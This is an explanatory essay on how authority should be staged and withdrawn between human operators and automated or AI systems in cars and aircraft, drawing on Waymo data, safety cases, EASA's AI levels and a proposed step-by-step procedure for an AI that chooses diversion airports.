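
A low crash rate can come from avoiding emergencies or from handling them well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers get into 10 emergencies per million miles and crash in 20% of them, while a cautious automated car gets into only 1 per million miles but crashes in 60% of its emergencies. The human drivers then have 2 crashes per million miles and the automated car has 0.6. Its crash rate is 70% lower, even though it is three times as likely to crash once an emergency begins.

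Such a car would be an excellent replacement for the driver. But its crash rate wouldn't justify letting the same software overrule a human driver in an emergency, as Toyota's Guardian would, because the human's driving would then largely determine how often emergencies arose. No evidence suggests that Waymo's cars handle emergencies this badly, but crashes per mile can't rule it out.

A better test is to put the software in emergencies that human drivers failed to handle. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is better evidence of how the software handles emergencies, since the first mostly reflects not speeding or driving drunk. However, these are Waymo's own simulations,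 and they include only emergencies that killed someone. They leave out those in which a person reacted well and everybody survived, so they can't show how often the software would do worse than a good driver.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software and exclude motorways, where it has driven too little to compare. Waymo says splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each one. Combining them is fair for estimating the effect of the service so far, but a new version could handle some rare emergency worse than the last, and the average would barely change for months.

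### Safety cases and the standards

Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Crash statistics later help to show whether the argument was right, but Waymo doesn't claim that they show its cars are safe enough.

For example, a carmaker might claim that its car won't hit people who step out from behind parked vans. It could support this with track tests, simulations and a calculation of stopping distances. It would have to state its assumptions, such as a maximum speed near parked vehicles. Others can then challenge each step. A safety case is useful for rare emergencies because it can combine kinds of evidence that no single statistic covers.

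UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for developers of driverless vehicles to produce a safety case of this kind. It lists hazards and mistakes that the argument has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. Developers also have to choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the cars are in use. In the example, the carmaker could count how often its cars pass parked vans too fast, which could expose a problem before anyone was hurt.

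Critics of safety cases can point to the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a conventional patrol aircraft that had one. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A company that writes the case for its own product has a strong incentive to do the same. An outside assessor helps if they are free to reject the case and know enough to look for what is missing.

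The United Nations is developing a regulation for automated driving systems that combines several of these approaches. A UNECE working party approved the text in January 2026 and passed it to the UN's main body for vehicle rules. Manufacturers would need a safety case and an audited safety management system. Authorities would check the manufacturers' claims with tests on tracks and public roads, and manufacturers would have to monitor the cars in service and report problems. The regulation is much broader than Regulation 157, which covers only automated lane keeping.

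Aviation is further behind on learned systems. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019. By August 2025, the committee had published a statement of concerns and a set of definitions (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Its main standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, will cover how to develop aircraft systems that use machine learning and how to justify confidence in them. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee planned at the time to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE later listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

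Aircraft makers have practical reasons to want the standard. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions helping pilots see in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve. With an agreed process, manufacturers would know what to document about their training data, and regulators would have something to check that documentation against. But regulators would still have to judge how much to trust a well-documented network, because nobody yet has enough experience to say how often networks developed this way have dangerous faults.

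## How should authority move as evidence accumulates?

Evidence about a machine's decisions builds up over years, so regulators don't have to settle its role permanently at the start. They can give it limited authority at first and expand that authority as its record grows, much as an airline promotes a copilot to captain, but they also have to be able to take authority away.

### Four stages, from apprentice to master

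Chignell and colleagues' Model Mastery Lifecycle has four stages, and it assumes that human ability at a task stays roughly constant while the AI model's ability rises. At first the model is clearly worse than a person, so a person supervises it. In the second stage it is useful enough to work as a partner. In the third, the "zone of uncertainty", nobody can be sure whether the person or the model is better, and the two may have to hand tasks back and forth. In the last stage, mastery, the model is indisputably better and can work almost alone.

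Even simple models often beat experts because they give the same answer to the same inputs, whereas a pilot may judge the same weather differently when tired. Human inconsistency is useful only when it reflects information the model lacks. A captain who rejects the model's choice of airport because she knows that fog forms there early should keep authority over it. If her rejections don't lead to better choices, the model may be ready for more authority. An airline could find out by recording every disagreement and judging afterwards whether the captain or the model was right.

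The third stage is the hardest to manage, and Chignell and colleagues say nobody can yet prescribe how people and AI should interact at this stage. They cite a study in which people felt threatened when a system offered to take over a task without being asked. A captain might turn down such an offer for that reason alone.

### Ability can fall as well as rise

The lifecycle is a hypothesis, and its weakest part is the assumption that authority rises steadily. A software update can make a system better on average but worse in the cases that matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 diversions are for bad weather and 10 are for smoke in the cabin. The old version chooses badly in 5% of the weather cases and 10% of the smoke cases, or 5.5 times in all. The new version chooses badly in 2% of the weather cases and 30% of the smoke cases, or 4.8 times in all. It makes fewer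 bad choices overall but is three times as likely to choose badly when there is smoke.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. An AI adviser that learned from ten years of flights may keep recommending an airport that has since cut its night staff. Chignell and colleagues want developers to test for this kind of drift and for unusual cases that a model can't handle.

Ability is also uneven, as the cockpit tests of language models showed. On the same flight, a system could merit more authority in one emergency and need supervision in another.

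Human ability also changes over time, since people lose skills they don't use. It therefore makes more sense to set a system's authority separately for each task, with room to lower it as well as raise it.

### How Europe's aviation regulator stages authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has planned for a similar progression. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI.

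| EASA level | What the AI does | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | None |
| 1: Assistance | Helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out | Partner |
| 2: Human-AI teaming | Chooses and carries out some actions, while a person oversees it and can override it | Partner |
| 3: Advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions with little or no human involvement | Defer to the AI |

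The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the largest. Under EASA's March 2024 guidance, a person at Level 2 remains accountable and can override the AI at any time. At Level 3 the AI has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or isn't involved at all.

The same guidance also restricts AI according to how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers classify components by this measure, and EASA said it would at first refuse machine-learned components in the most critical classes, at any level. It planned to revisit this once it had more experience. An AI could therefore gain authority over minor tasks while still being barred from those where a failure could destroy an aircraft.

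The levels give little indication of how much time the person has to act. A machine-learned version of the fighter system Auto GCAS might count as Level 2 because the pilot could override it, but an unconscious pilot can't oversee anything. EASA warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic when something has gone wrong.

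EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover only Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on the agency's conference in Cologne on 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 has only a draft concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. Europe therefore has no proposed AI rules that would let a machine-learned system make an emergency decision the crew could not override.

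### Why EASA didn't accept flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider giving conventional automation a larger role. One pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, with more automation to support the pilot who was awake. Airlines already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. The plan would extend the time alone to between two and two and a half hours, and might later lead to airliners with a single pilot.

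EASA commissioned a study of whether flying airliners with one pilot at the controls, for part or all of a flight, would be as safe as today's flights with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that in some situations nobody could show that it would be as safe.

One reason is that a lone pilot might fall ill without anyone noticing. In an earlier simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The available sensors are less accurate than a human colleague, especially when a pilot is confused but still awake. Software could look for illogical inputs instead, but a pilot in cruise may not need to make any inputs for long periods.

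Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem immediately, because grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes after sleep. A rule could keep the woken pilot out of decisions until the grogginess wore off, but most pilots in the simulator had trouble following such a rule. They thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency on her own aircraft.

The lone pilot also has nobody to check her decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The pilots discovered the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together, using a standard method that covers the facts, options, risks and benefits before the choice. Pilots also reported boredom, and healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

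The study is limited because its experiments had few participants and the manufacturers didn't give Rutten and colleagues details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot. In one simulator test, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had just been woken. So the study didn't establish that the plan is dangerous. But a change that removes a working safeguard should be shown to be as safe as the arrangement it replaces, and the plan's supporters haven't shown that.

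EASA responded that new cockpit technology must first prove beneficial on normal flights with two pilots. This lets an airline compare the technology with the second pilot it might replace. Suppose second pilots catch 100 errors in a year, and a machine running alongside them flags 95 of those plus 20 that both pilots missed. Replacing the second pilot would be a serious mistake if the five errors the machine missed would all have caused accidents and the extra 20 were trivial, even though the machine caught more errors overall.

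### A promotion on the road and one in the cockpit

UN Regulation 157 for Level 3 cars shows how quickly regulators can expand an automated system's authority. Its original limit of 60 km/h mostly restricted the cars to traffic jams, but in June 2022 the UN's vehicle regulators agreed to raise it to 130 km/h and to allow automatic lane changes. A car at 130 km/h needs nearly five times as much road to brake as a car at 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz had begun selling the first system approved under the regulation only a month earlier, so the regulators can't have had much evidence of how ordinary drivers used such a system.

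Their defence is that the amendment only raised the maximum speed that can be approved. Each carmaker still has to satisfy an approval authority that its own system is safe at the higher speed. In December 2024 Mercedes won German approval for 95 km/h, which is less than the rules allowed, and only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. But when a carmaker drops such a feature because few people buy it, it stops collecting the experience that might justify the next increase in authority.

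Merlin Labs is taking a slower route with its AI pilot. It plans to fly the system beside human pilots first and has made hundreds of test flights towards FAA certification, CNN reports. It also has a contract worth more than $100 million to eventually bring the system to the US Air Force's C-130 cargo planes. That could provide many flying hours without airline passengers on board, but the evidence would only partly carry over to airline flights because military cargo missions are different.

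Merlin's chief executive says the aim is to build trust. Trust alone is a poor reason to give a system more authority, because pilots can come to trust a system that is untested in hard cases. A record of the actions pilots refuse to authorise would be better evidence, especially if someone also checked for bad actions they authorised.

### A procedure for choosing a diversion airport

The following illustrative procedure covers one task, choosing where to divert. Its numbers are invented and no regulator or airline is known to use it, but it combines practices that companies and regulators already apply elsewhere. At every step, separate conventional software limits the AI to open airports that are within fuel range and have a long enough runway.

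| Step | Evidence needed first | Who approves | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run silently:** the AI records its choice, and the crew don't see it | Simulated emergencies, including faulty sensors | The airline, once the regulator accepts that the equipment can't affect the flight | Any effect on the flight |
| **Advise:** the crew name an airport, then see the AI's choice | 300 real diversions without an unsafe choice, and simulator trials in which crews do better with the AI than without it | The regulator, and then the airline for its own crews | Six unsafe choices in 200 diversions, crews who accept planted errors, or a software update |
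| **Act unless vetoed:** the AI turns the aircraft towards its airport after 60 seconds unless the crew object | Trials in which overloaded crews veto planted errors in time and do better than with advice alone | The regulator, for named emergencies only | One unsafe turn that the crew failed to veto, or a software update |
| **Act alone:** the crew can't veto the choice | Trials in which the AI chooses better than impaired crews and almost never mistakes a fit crew for an impaired one | The regulator, under rules that don't yet exist | One case of overruling a fit crew, or a software update |

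An airline that makes 150,000 flights a year and diverts one in 500 would collect 300 diversions in a year of running the AI silently alongside its crews. If the AI made no unsafe choice in those 300, the airline could be 95% confident that the AI's rate of unsafe choices is below 1%. Experienced pilots would judge the crews' choices as well as the AI's, because the airline also needs to know the crews' error rate, and they wouldn't be told which was which. Most of these diversions would be for weather or closed airports, so evidence on smoke and engine failures would have to come mainly from simulators.

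Silent running can't show how crews respond to advice, so the trials for the second step would include planted errors, like the Hanover recommendation that misled pilots in the diversion study. The airline would go ahead only if the AI's help outweighed the bad advice crews accepted and the good advice they rejected.

At the third step, the AI's choice goes ahead unless the captain vetoes it. This suits a diversion better than many emergency tasks because the crew can undo a turn. An airliner at 800 km/h covers about 27 kilometres in two minutes, so a captain who vetoes the choice two minutes late loses roughly four minutes, counting the flight back. Four minutes could still be too many when smoke is spreading, so the regulator would approve this step only for emergencies in which overloaded crews tend to choose too slowly.

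When the crew is fit, the AI might never deserve the fourth step, acting alone. There are usually minutes to discuss which airport to choose, and the captain may know something about her passengers that the AI doesn't. The case for acting alone is strongest when the crew is short of oxygen and may confidently reject the right airport. But the AI would then have to judge whether the crew's objection counted. That is a separate task with its own error rate, so the AI would have to earn authority for it step by step too.

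Approval shouldn't rest with the developer or the pilots alone. Chignell and colleagues observe that experts tend to recognise a model's mastery too late, while people with less knowledge tend to assume it too early. A company selling the system also has an incentive to call it ready.

How quickly a system loses authority has to depend on the reason. If two airspeed sensors disagree during a flight, the system should immediately drop back to giving advice or switch itself off. After a software update, the developer can replay all the stored diversions overnight, but good results mean little if it trained the new version on the same cases. The update should also go through a new period of silent running.

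A slow decline is harder to detect. Six or more unsafe choices in 200 diversions is a reasonable alarm, because that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the AI's true rate of unsafe choices is still 1%. But if the rate has tripled to 3%, the same alarm would miss the change almost half the time, so the higher steps also have triggers that need only one event.

### What if pilots can no longer take the task back?

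Demoting an AI assumes that a person can still do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" gives a strong reason to doubt this, which is that operators lose the skills they will need when the automation fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents and adds that beginners who rely on AI may never acquire those skills. It is a position paper about software agents, not pilots, but there is also evidence from cockpits.

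Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying had mostly survived lack of practice. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand and found that this skill suffers too. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Lack of practice is the most likely explanation, though the comparison doesn't prove it because the two groups may differ in other ways.

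Choosing an airport depends mainly on the mental skills that gave Casner's pilots trouble. If pilots get worse at these skills, an AI could be promoted without having improved. In the earlier example of a slow task, the human failed in about 3 real emergencies over ten million operations, while the AI did harm 12 times. If lack of practice raised the human's failures to 15, promoting the AI would appear to reduce harm from 15 cases to 12, even though there were only about 3 before the human's skills declined. To prevent this, regulators can compare the AI with pilots who have practised recently.

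People usually answer the objection by proposing more practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between roles and reserving work for them that preserves their skills. In June 2026 the FAA (2026) and EASA pledged to modernise training so that pilots stay competent in automated cockpits, but they didn't say how much practice that would take.

Practicing diversion decisions may take fairly little effort. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year and diverts on one in 500 makes the real decision less than once a year on average. Her skill must come mostly from simulators and from thinking about possible airports on ordinary flights. She would keep doing both if the AI showed its choice only after she had entered hers.

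The objection is much weaker for the fastest tasks. An unconscious pilot can't pull up, so Auto GCAS took away no skill in that case. Automatic braking for pedestrians might make drivers less watchful, but practice wouldn't enable them to react in a fifth of a second.

### What does waiting cost?

The opposite objection is that promoting AI cautiously kills people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, early release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

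A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year on trips that an automated car could make. The cars are 10% safer than human drivers now and will improve steadily to 90% safer over ten years. Releasing them now instead of waiting the ten years would save an average of 500 lives a year, or 5,000 in all.

Chignell and colleagues describe promoting a model that makes things worse as a Type I error, and holding back one that would make things better as a Type II error. They favour strong evidence before promotion, as statisticians do before rejecting a default assumption, but warn against making too many Type II errors to avoid Type I errors. The present arrangement is the safe default in this analogy, which is slightly misleading. If people fail often at a task, keeping them in charge also leads to deaths, though nobody investigates these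 as failures of regulation.

One objection to Kalra and Groves is that early crashes could turn the public against the technology. In the example, if a scandal delayed the much safer cars by six years, 5,400 more people would die, which exceeds the number early release had saved. Nobody can predict such a reaction reliably, but after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company lost its permits and eventually its funding. Early release can also shift harm onto people who never agreed to it, such as a pedestrian a human driver would have seen.

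The case for giving an AI authority quickly also depends on the task. Suppose a regulator requires 99 failure-free emergencies instead of 9 before letting an AI act. With the error rates used earlier, the 90 extra emergencies take about nine million operations. In the fast task, the human would fail in about 27 of those emergencies, while the AI would have done harm about 11 times, so waiting leads to about 16 more harms. In the slow task, the human would fail about 3 times, so waiting prevents about 8 harms. The regulator doesn't know these rates beforehand, but can start silent running early to estimate them while people still make the decisions.
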